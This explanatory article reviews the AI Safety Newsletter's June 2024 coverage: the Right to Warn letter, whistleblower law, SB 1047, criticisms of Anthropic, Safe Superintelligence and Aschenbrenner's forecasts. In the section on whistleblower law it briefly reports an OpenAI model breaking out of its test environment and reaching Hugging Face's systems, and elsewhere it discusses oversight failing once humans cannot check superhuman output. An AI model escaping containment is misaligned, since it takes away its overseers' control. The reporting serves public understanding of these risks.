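# The AI Safety Newsletter in June 2024: the Right to Warn Letter and Situational Awareness

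## What was the AI Safety Newsletter, and what did it report in June 2024?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes the AI Safety Newsletter, a free newsletter about artificial intelligence and its risks. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that conducts safety research, helps build the field of safety researchers and advocates for safety standards. In June 2024 the newsletter covered two documents by current and former employees of AI companies, most of them at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter, called for AI company staff to be free to speak about risks. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, could arrive by 2027. In the same month a California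 Assembly committee took up SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and OpenAI's former chief scientist founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence Inc.

CAIS writes the newsletter for a general audience, and issues open with the line "No technical background required." A typical issue has two or three short stories followed by a list of links with one-sentence descriptions. The first issue appeared on 10 April 2023. According to the post dates on the Effective Altruism Forum (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter*, 2023), issues came out weekly until early September of that year, then fortnightly, then with gaps of up to five weeks by the spring of 2024. The newsletter's own archive shows an issue every two weeks through the second half of 2026, with #86 appearing on 24 November. Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, sign the current issues. In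 the summer of 2024, readers thanked an Alexa and an Andrew in the comments. CAIS counted more than 20,000 subscribers in the autumn of 2024 and advertised over 44,000 on a later copy of its site.

### May and June 2024

- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the company's Superalignment team with him, resigned within hours.
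- 17 May: News broke that OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team, its group for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) safe.
- 30 May: CAIS published issue #36.
- 4 June: The Right to Warn letter and *Situational Awareness* appeared.
- 18 June: CAIS published issue #37. On the same day SB 1047 had its first hearing in an Assembly committee.
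- 19 June: Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence Inc.
- 9 July: CAIS published issue #38.

OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team less than a year before, in July 2023, and CAIS had put the launch in the title of issue #14. When he left, Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had taken second place to products. Sutskever had been one of the board members who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Issues #36 and #37 reported none of this and did not mention either departure, although #36 did link to the news that OpenAI was forming a new safety and security committee.

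The documents are inconsistent about dates. CAIS wrote on 18 June that both the letter and the essays had come out "last week", though two weeks had passed. The Assembly committee's staff dated the letter to 2 June.

### Issue #37: the antitrust inquiries and OpenAI

Issue #37, the Center for AI Safety's *US Launches Antitrust Investigations* (2024), took its title from its first story. The Right to Warn letter, covered in two paragraphs, and the *Situational Awareness* essays came later in the issue. In the audio version, the antitrust story and the section on criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic each run a little under three minutes, and the section on *Situational Awareness* runs about three and a half.

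The antitrust story relayed a report in *The New York Times* that the Department of Justice would look into Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would look into Microsoft and OpenAI. The concerns about Nvidia were that its software locks customers into its chips and that it chooses how to distribute scarce hardware among them. The concern about Microsoft was its close ties to start-ups. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. It had also hired a co-founder and nearly all the staff of another company, Inflection AI, and paid $650 million in licensing agreements, which together gave it much of what a takeover would have. CAIS added that the FTC had already opened a broader inquiry in January 2024 into partnerships between large technology companies and AI start-ups.

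CAIS used the word "launches" in its headline, which slightly overstated how far the agencies had gone. Meyer (2024), in *AI's regulatory troubles pile up as U.S. prepares antitrust probes*, described a deal between the agencies to open investigations, and CAIS itself wrote in its second sentence that they had agreed to investigate.

By late July, Microsoft had given up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and Apple had dropped its plan to take one. The Center for AI Safety's *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy*, issue #39, attributed both moves to antitrust scrutiny. The January inquiry ended with a staff report on partnerships between the largest cloud computing companies and AI developers (FTC, 2025). In a related private suit, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed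 their antitrust claim but kept the rest of the case out of arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. None of this amounts to a finding that Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI broke competition law. In October 2026, in a separate matter, the FTC sought records on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

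CAIS began its coverage of OpenAI with the letter and the background to it. Departing employees had been made to choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company, and risking the loss of vested equity typically worth millions. By the time of the newsletter, OpenAI had promised to end this practice.

The newsletter also covered an interview with Helen Toner, a member of the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and the board's only public explanation had been that he was "not consistently candid" with it. Toner gave three reasons for the dismissal. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's venture capital fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said he had tried to get her off the board after she published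 a research paper that angered him.

CAIS reported this without a reply from Altman or OpenAI, so readers got only Toner's side of the dispute. By then Toner was also publicly advocating regulation. Three weeks earlier, #36 had cited an essay in which she and another former director, Tasha McCauley, argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. The claim about who owned the fund does not depend on Toner's word. CAIS had linked to that story in February 2024, noting that Altman had told Congress he held no equity in OpenAI. But the newsletter offered only Toner's account of what the board knew about the fund, and when.

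### The criticisms of Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a reputation as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) listed five reasons to doubt that reputation. A reader posted numbered replies in a comment under the issue, addressed to CAIS, and suggested that some of the text "should probably be updated". The replies vary considerably in quality.

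CAIS wrote that Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had published a newsletter "apparently advocating against key AI regulation proposals". The reader answered that Clark had supported other rules in the same essay. Both statements can be true, but CAIS's was incomplete, and half a sentence about Clark's support for other rules would have fixed it.

The next charge was that Anthropic had joined TechNet, a lobbying group that formally opposed SB 1047. The reader objected that membership does not commit a company to every position a trade association takes. That is correct, and Anthropic went on to take a different position from TechNet's. *California AI Legislation*, issue #40 from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), summarised a letter that Anthropic sent the Assembly in the summer: the company would support the bill if legislators greatly narrowed enforcement before any harm had occurred,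 removed the proposed state regulator and dropped the identity checks on large cloud customers. These changes would have taken out a large part of the bill, so CAIS had reason to wonder how far Anthropic's support for regulation went, even if its TechNet membership was weak evidence for that doubt.

The most serious disagreement was about testing. According to CAIS, Anthropic had released Claude 3 without first giving the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates models, the access it had "seemingly committed to" in November 2023. CAIS had made the same charge against AI labs in general in the subtitle of issue #34. The reader replied that the claim came from a single article in which others had found several inaccuracies, and that the institute had since published evaluations of several leading models. The evaluations do little to defend Anthropic, because they were published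 in May and don't show whether the institute had access before the March release. The objection about the single source is stronger, because CAIS stated as fact that Anthropic had not shared the model and hedged only on whether the company had promised to. But the reader's own evidence was a thread on X, which is not enough to show that the article was wrong. A fair reading is that the charge was contested and that CAIS should have told its readers so. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute's American counterpart early access to new models, as CAIS noted in issue #41, *The Next Generation of Compute Scale*.

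CAIS also reported accusations of "safety-washing", which means presenting other work as progress on safety. Some critics thought that an Anthropic paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, overstated the company's contribution to existing results. The reader didn't address this complaint and only pointed to different Anthropic research, published that week, which safety researchers had praised.

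The last point concerned the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold the company to safety over profit. CAIS observed that little was public about the trust and its powers. The reader replied that the original critic had since posted new information from Anthropic that made the situation look less severe. This was a real update, but CAIS had worded its claim cautiously.

The reader's points about Clark, the testing report and the trust gave CAIS grounds for a short correction, but a May 2026 copy of the issue has none. The other side appears only in the comments.

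### The publisher's interest in SB 1047

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by promoting it and working with the legislator who carries it. State Senator Scott Wiener carried SB 1047. The staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), lists three sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy body linked to CAIS. It also lists TechNet among the opponents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis lists the same three sponsors.

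So on the day legislators had this list in front of them, CAIS criticised Anthropic for joining TechNet, an opponent of the bill, without mentioning that CAIS's own sister organisation was sponsoring the bill. The omission doesn't make the statement about TechNet false, but any reader weighing the criticism would want to know about the sponsorship.

CAIS disclosed the connection inconsistently but was not hiding it. In February, its *A New AI Policy Bill in California* introduced the bill with a note in brackets about the Action Fund, and CAIS disclosed the connection again in August and after the governor's veto. A list of the issues that touched on the bill or on Safe Superintelligence shows the inconsistency.

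| Issue | Date | Relevant contents | Action Fund's sponsorship mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| #31 | 21 February 2024 | Introduction to SB 1047 | Yes |
| #36 | 30 May 2024 | Case for binding law; link to an explainer on SB 1047 | No |
| #37 | 18 June 2024 | Right to Warn letter; *Situational Awareness*; TechNet's opposition to SB 1047 | No |
| #38 | 9 July 2024 | One line on Safe Superintelligence; SB 1047 as a model for lawmakers; link to the dispute over the bill | No |
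| #40 | August 2024 | Lead story on SB 1047 | Yes |
| #41 | September 2024 | Safe Superintelligence raises $1 billion; legislature passes SB 1047 | No |
| #42 | Week after the veto of 29 September 2024 | Lead story on the veto | Yes |

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) disclosed the sponsorship when the bill was the main story but forgot it when the bill came up in passing, though passing mentions can still be advocacy. In *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, issue #36 (its web address has the number 35), CAIS discussed the safety commitments that 16 technology companies had just made at a summit in Seoul. It called them useful but unenforceable, wrote that they did not deserve most of the safety movement's political energy, and concluded that binding legal requirements were necessary. A reader with experience of other industries objected that breaking a voluntary promise has consequences,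 including lost trust and possible liability for deceptive advertising, and that such promises are often the first step towards law. The link to the explainer on SB 1047 was at the end of the same issue.

Issue #38, *Supreme Court Decision Could Limit Federal Ability to Regulate AI*, went further. A few days earlier, the Supreme Court had ended the rule that courts defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) responded that lawmakers should now write laws specific to AI, and gave SB 1047 as its example. This was an odd example because the ruling concerned federal agencies and SB 1047 was a state bill. Of all the omissions, the one in this issue is the hardest to excuse, because CAIS was plainly endorsing the bill.

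The newsletter was a poor guide to the bill's progress that summer in another way. Issue #38 linked to an article on opposition from Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and to Wiener's reply. Issue #39 did not cover the bill, and #40 covered the 15 August amendments. CAIS did not describe the Assembly committee's June changes in any issue from #37 to #42. Those changes removed the exemption for models no more capable than those already known to be safe, so a subscriber who relied on the February introduction would have believed the exemption was still in the bill.

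## What did the Right to Warn letter demand, and what did Safe Superintelligence Inc. promise?

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The letter grew out of the dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that former employees could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. According to a passage of Piper's article quoted in Futurism, people who signed and later broke the terms also risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Start-up staff often accept lower salaries in return for such a stake. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take it back "egregious and unusual".

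OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

Sam Altman apologised within a day or so, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked documents signed by senior executives, including Altman, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, which gave that company sweeping powers over the equity. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that he had read the relevant passages. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who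 had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, rejected Altman's account. In April 2025 Markov and 11 other former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about his part in the practice.

### The argument and the four principles

The exit agreements were one company's practice, but Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the whole industry lacked effective oversight. AI companies knew a great deal that outsiders did not about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the various risks were. They had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public, and they had strong financial reasons to avoid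 oversight. Until governments could oversee them effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements kept those employees quiet. Whistleblower law did little for them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated.

The legal part of this argument has held up well. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protections, described much the same gap in August 2026. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private-sector protections generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. Their example was an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in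 the summer of 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body.

The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
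2. The company will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees may raise such concerns with the same bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
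4. The company will not retaliate against current and former employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

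The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the group included nine current and former OpenAI employees, two fewer than the letter lists. It summarised the demands as freedom to share risk-related criticism without fear of retaliation. This fairly describes the first and third principles, but it leaves out the anonymous channel and the signatories' most controversial request, that companies tolerate some leaks of confidential information.

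The letter describes no specific incident and accuses no company by name. Readers had to look to the press for what the signatories had seen, and there Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI. Platformer titled its article *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The lack of detail weakens the letter as evidence that OpenAI was hiding something dangerous. It weakens the case for the four principles much less, since people under confidentiality agreements could hardly be expected to break them to prove their point.

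OpenAI replied politely but made no new commitments. A spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. The company also pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff.

### Should employees be free to publish confidential information?

The fourth principle is harder to defend than the other three because it asks a company to give up control over its secrets. An employee who publishes details of a weak safeguard, or of a model's ability to help with an attack, may give attackers the information they need. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a mistaken report to a regulator can be corrected quietly. A company that expects leaks may also tell fewer of its staff about risks, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem.

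The wording does not settle these worries. Unlike the third principle, the fourth has no explicit exception for trade secrets, only a statement that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". The signatories also did not define when a process has "failed" or say who decides. In practice the employee would decide, perhaps with only a partial view of the facts.

The argument for the principle is that employees could go straight to the public only while their company lacked an adequate anonymous process. The signatories accepted that once such a process existed, employees should use it first, so a company that disliked the idea could narrow it by building a channel that people trusted. The alternatives in June 2024 were poor, because an internal hotline reports to the company whose conduct is in question, and no American regulator had clear authority over most of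 the risks the signatories had in mind. The principle would also bind only the company, so it would stop an employer from retaliating but would not protect a leaker from criminal law.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 shows that a rule of this type can work in law. It protects people who go public if earlier reports brought no appropriate action, or if they have good reason to believe that the danger to the public is imminent. But the Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain fields, while the signatories also wanted protection for warnings about lawful conduct. The principle is defensible as a last resort, but it needs explicit conditions like the Directive's, which the letter lacks.

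### What came of the demands

Companies moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI dropped the equity threat before the letter appeared. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its safety policy that it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Twelve former OpenAI employees openly criticised the company in court in 2025. However, no leading AI company is known to have adopted all four principles, and a company can later change the promises in its policies.

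In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy for raising concerns, including the anonymous hotline. This fell short of the letter's second principle, which called for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent body.

It is difficult to tell whether companies have stopped retaliating. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety a few weeks earlier. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern, but their stronger point is that almost nobody outside the company can establish why she was fired. A company's own promise cannot resolve this kind of dispute, though a court sometimes can.

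The signatories addressed their letter to companies, but legislators were using it within two weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of SB 1047 with three paragraphs from the letter. It attributed the letter to current and former OpenAI employees, omitting the two signatories from Google DeepMind. The committee's staff presented the bill as a way to strengthen the "weak obligations" to share information that the signatories had complained about.

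SB 1047 also had a whistleblower clause. It would have forbidden developers to stop employees from giving the state Attorney General information they reasonably believed showed a breach of the bill, or to retaliate afterwards. Developers would have had to tell staff working on covered models, the large and costly models subject to the bill, about these rights. The Attorney General could have published a complaint, or a summary of it, if that served the public interest.

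The clause would have protected only reports of violations, a limit the signatories had criticized in existing law. The limit mattered less here because the bill would also have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, so a warning about such a risk would often have been a report of a violation. The clause gave employees no right to publish anything themselves. It left that decision to the Attorney General, which is a sensible answer to the worry about careless leaks, provided the Attorney General acts. Wiener had promised the committee that he would expand the protections, but the governor vetoed the bill that September.

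California's SB 53, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, which makes part of the second principle compulsory. It also protects those employees if they go to the Attorney General or federal authorities. A safety warning qualifies only if the danger is "catastrophic", which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who discovered the same danger would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because the law gives some employees real rights, but child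 safety concerns like those at OpenAI in January would probably fall well below its threshold.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closer to what the signatories wanted. It would protect private-sector AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. It would also bar contract terms that send future disputes to private arbitration, out of public view. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill that would also cover contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the Act's best chance of a vote.

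Congress had not passed either version when they wrote in August. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled.

The EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, starting on 2 August 2026 under its original timetable. The table compares the four measures.

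| Measure | What staff could report | Who could receive the report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024 text) | Breaches of the bill | Attorney General | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of the law | The company, the Attorney General, federal authorities | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of federal law | The company, regulators, Congress | Before Congress |
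| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public | Due to apply from August 2026 |

None of the American measures would protect an employee who gave confidential information to a newspaper, so the signatories have gained nothing on the fourth principle in the United States, where most of them worked.

### A second letter: "Pacing the Frontier"

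Two years later, far more AI company staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of 28 July 2026 about the growing use of AI to carry out AI research. They warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier" (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the aim as having the means to slow down if necessary.

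*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list posted on the first day, has 1,134 signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote a few days later. Nanda signed both letters, and Daniel Ziegler, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, appears to have signed both too.

Fewer than a quarter of the signatories on that first list were anonymous, compared with almost half in 2024. Signing was much riskier in 2024, when the signatories were making demands of their own employers. In 2026 the request went to the government, and Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist were among those making it, so their employees needed little courage to sign. The lower share of anonymous signatories therefore doesn't necessarily show that AI companies had become more open to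 criticism. It is perhaps more interesting that 267 people still withheld their names.

The later letter showed that concerns once confined to a few departing researchers had spread to the top of the industry. Lau and colleagues report that in September a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic over existential risk went viral, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. These steps were voluntary, and the 2024 signatories had argued that voluntary steps were no substitute for outside oversight.

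### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever, who also signed "Pacing the Frontier", founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) in June 2024 with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. On its website, the company announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, with a business model that would leave both "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

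The Right to Warn letter had said two weeks earlier that special corporate governance structures were not enough to overcome the financial incentives of AI companies. SSI's site did not describe even a structure of this kind. It said that the company's investors and business model were aligned with its goal, but mentioned no trust, charter or outside body that could hold it to this. Having no product to sell removes one source of pressure, but it also leaves SSI dependent on investors, who will eventually expect a return.

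SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no revenue or product, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Gross, then chief executive, left that summer for Meta's new superintelligence unit, and Sutskever took over.

In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research, because today's models generalise much worse than people do. He also said that SSI might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first. He argued that waiting might be impractical if progress took longer than expected, and that letting the world see powerful AI at work was valuable. This is a reasonable argument about safety, but it weakens the original promise, since a company that releases products has to think about customers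 and competitors.

By July 2026 SSI had raised more than $7 billion. That month Nvidia made a large investment and agreed to supply chips that would increase SSI's computing power tenfold, as SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia had seen some of this research, but SSI had not publicly released any notable model or paper.

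In August Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within weeks. Others hinted at a system that keeps learning after training ends. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated these rumours, along with an unsourced estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. No release has been confirmed since, and SSI has published no safety research, so outsiders cannot check whether SSI's safety work is ahead of its capabilities. They must rely on the company's word and on whatever its employees feel free to say.

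## What did Situational Awareness argue, and how have its forecasts fared?

Leopold Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian at nineteen. He later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, and the company fired him in April 2024, a month before it disbanded the team. OpenAI believed he had leaked sensitive information. He says he only asked outside experts for feedback on a document about safety research, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

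When Aschenbrenner announced *Situational Awareness* in June, he wrote that virtually nobody was "pricing in" what was coming in AI. He meant this partly in the financial sense. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which summarized the 165 pages, noted that he had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was running a multibillion-dollar hedge fund with large bets on power generation. He therefore profits if investors come to share his view, though the bets also suggest that he still believes what he wrote about electricity.

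### Counting the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he called its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on extending past trends in how AI models improve.

The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Algorithmic efficiency had improved at about the same rate, so each year a developer needed about a third as much computing power to reach a given level of performance. Aschenbrenner multiplied the two gains and called the result "effective compute". At his rates, effective compute grows by (0.5 + 0.5) × 4 = 4 orders of magnitude in four years, or 10,000-fold.

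His best guess was higher, at about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He expected two or three from computing power and one to three from efficiency, so a total of five requires at least one of them to beat its trend. The gap between the trends and his guess nearly disappears if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, because that leaves more than five years until the end of 2027. But he described the period as four years, over which the trends give only a tenth of his guess.

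The step from effective compute to AGI is much less exact. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-2 and GPT-4 were 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude apart in effective compute, and compared the gap to that between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He reasoned that another jump of that size could produce a model as capable as a PhD or an expert. He admitted that the comparison with children was flawed. He could use trend lines to predict how much effective compute a model would have, but he had to judge informally what abilities would result.

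Aschenbrenner called the remaining source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model make better use of abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or using software tools. He could not measure the gains on the same scale, but they were large. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5%. The version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later training and tools raised this to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought that models still needed background knowledge of the job, the ability to operate a computer, and above all more time to think. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred words, or about a few minutes of human thought. A model that could do so for millions of words could take on projects lasting months.

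The main threat to the forecast was the "data wall", the problem that developers were running out of text to train models on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process, while a large public archive of the internet contained about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. Developers can train on the same text several times, but after about 16 repetitions a model learns almost nothing more. Without a new method, extra computing power would stop improving models.

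Aschenbrenner expected the labs to find one. He compared existing models to a student who skims a mathematics textbook once, and argued that models could learn far more from the same page by attempting the exercises and correcting their mistakes. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, had learned in a similar way, first from human games and then by playing against itself. His expectation was reasonable, but he had no published results to support it, and he conceded that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

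### From AGI to a government project

AI research takes place on computers, so an AI system could do it without robots or a laboratory. Aschenbrenner estimated in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that by 2027 the industry's chips could run AI systems equivalent to 100 million human researchers. These systems might make a decade's worth of algorithmic progress in a year or less, adding another five orders of magnitude and turning AGI into superintelligence.

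Aschenbrenner assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for experiments. He also expected the last parts of a researcher's job to be hard to automate, so human staff would slow down the rest of the work until those parts were automated. His rough timetable had an early automated researcher in 2026 or 2027, the tenfold speed-up by 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He credited the best counter-argument to a friend, James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of machine learning academics contribute so little to progress at the leading labs. If the reason is that they lack chips, automated researchers might have the same problem.

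In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. He argued that a lead in superintelligence could even allow a country to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, and concluded that the US had to stay ahead of China.

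Aschenbrenner thought the United States was about to lose its lead to theft. In *Lock Down the Labs* he predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He argued that no company could protect itself properly alone, because that would require data centres cut off from the internet, security clearances for researchers and constant testing by the intelligence agencies. This was one of his reasons for expecting the government to take charge. In *IV. The Project* he forecast that Washington would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also called it the only sane option, because he thought the alternative was to leave private chief executives in command of the most powerful weapon ever built.

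### What the newsletter left out

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) summarised the route to AGI accurately, including the data wall, but its account of Aschenbrenner's policies was less accurate. It wrote that the US should begin by securing model weights. Aschenbrenner wanted this work to start at once because it would take years, but he thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good and that protecting algorithmic secrets was arguably more urgent. CAIS also reported his idea of offering other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own, but omitted his condition that the US should make the offer only once it was clearly going to win. He considered a safety treaty before then "fanciful", so the omission made him seem more cooperative than he was in the essays.

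CAIS left out the government project and the chapter on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This was a strange choice for a safety organisation. Aschenbrenner explained in *IIIc. Superalignment* that developers steer their models by having people rate the answers, and that this will fail once people can no longer tell good answers from bad. For example, nobody could check a million lines of code in a programming language the AI had just invented. He thought researchers could solve the problem by "muddling through". They would use AI assistants to help spot errors, test whether honesty learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones, and study what happens inside the models. Once they trusted a slightly superhuman system, they would use it to align its successors.

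The plan depends on AI being good at alignment research, and the early results are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen et al., 2026), AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), where models chose the better of two safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. AI can already do useful work when success is easy to measure, but it often would not be easy to measure in a rapid transition to superintelligence, the situation Aschenbrenner feared most.

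### Would an American lead make superintelligence safer?

CAIS ended its summary by objecting to Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US prevent a close race by extending its lead. Aschenbrenner agreed that countries in a race would neglect safety. But according to CAIS, he also admitted that the US was unlikely to keep its lead once China "wakes up" to AGI. In that case, CAIS argued, American acceleration would only make the race worse.

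The objection is good, but it overstates what Aschenbrenner conceded. He wrote that China had a clear path to catching up unless American labs improved their security. If they did, he expected them to stay well ahead. In response to the charge that racing is dangerous, he argued that with a two-year lead the US could stop for six months at a critical moment or devote much of its computing power to safety, but with a two-month lead it could do neither.

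For this to work, the US would have to keep a long lead and then be willing to give up part of it. The second condition is more doubtful. Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge partly because he did not trust competing companies to slow down, but a government that believed a few months could decide a war would also have strong reasons to keep going.

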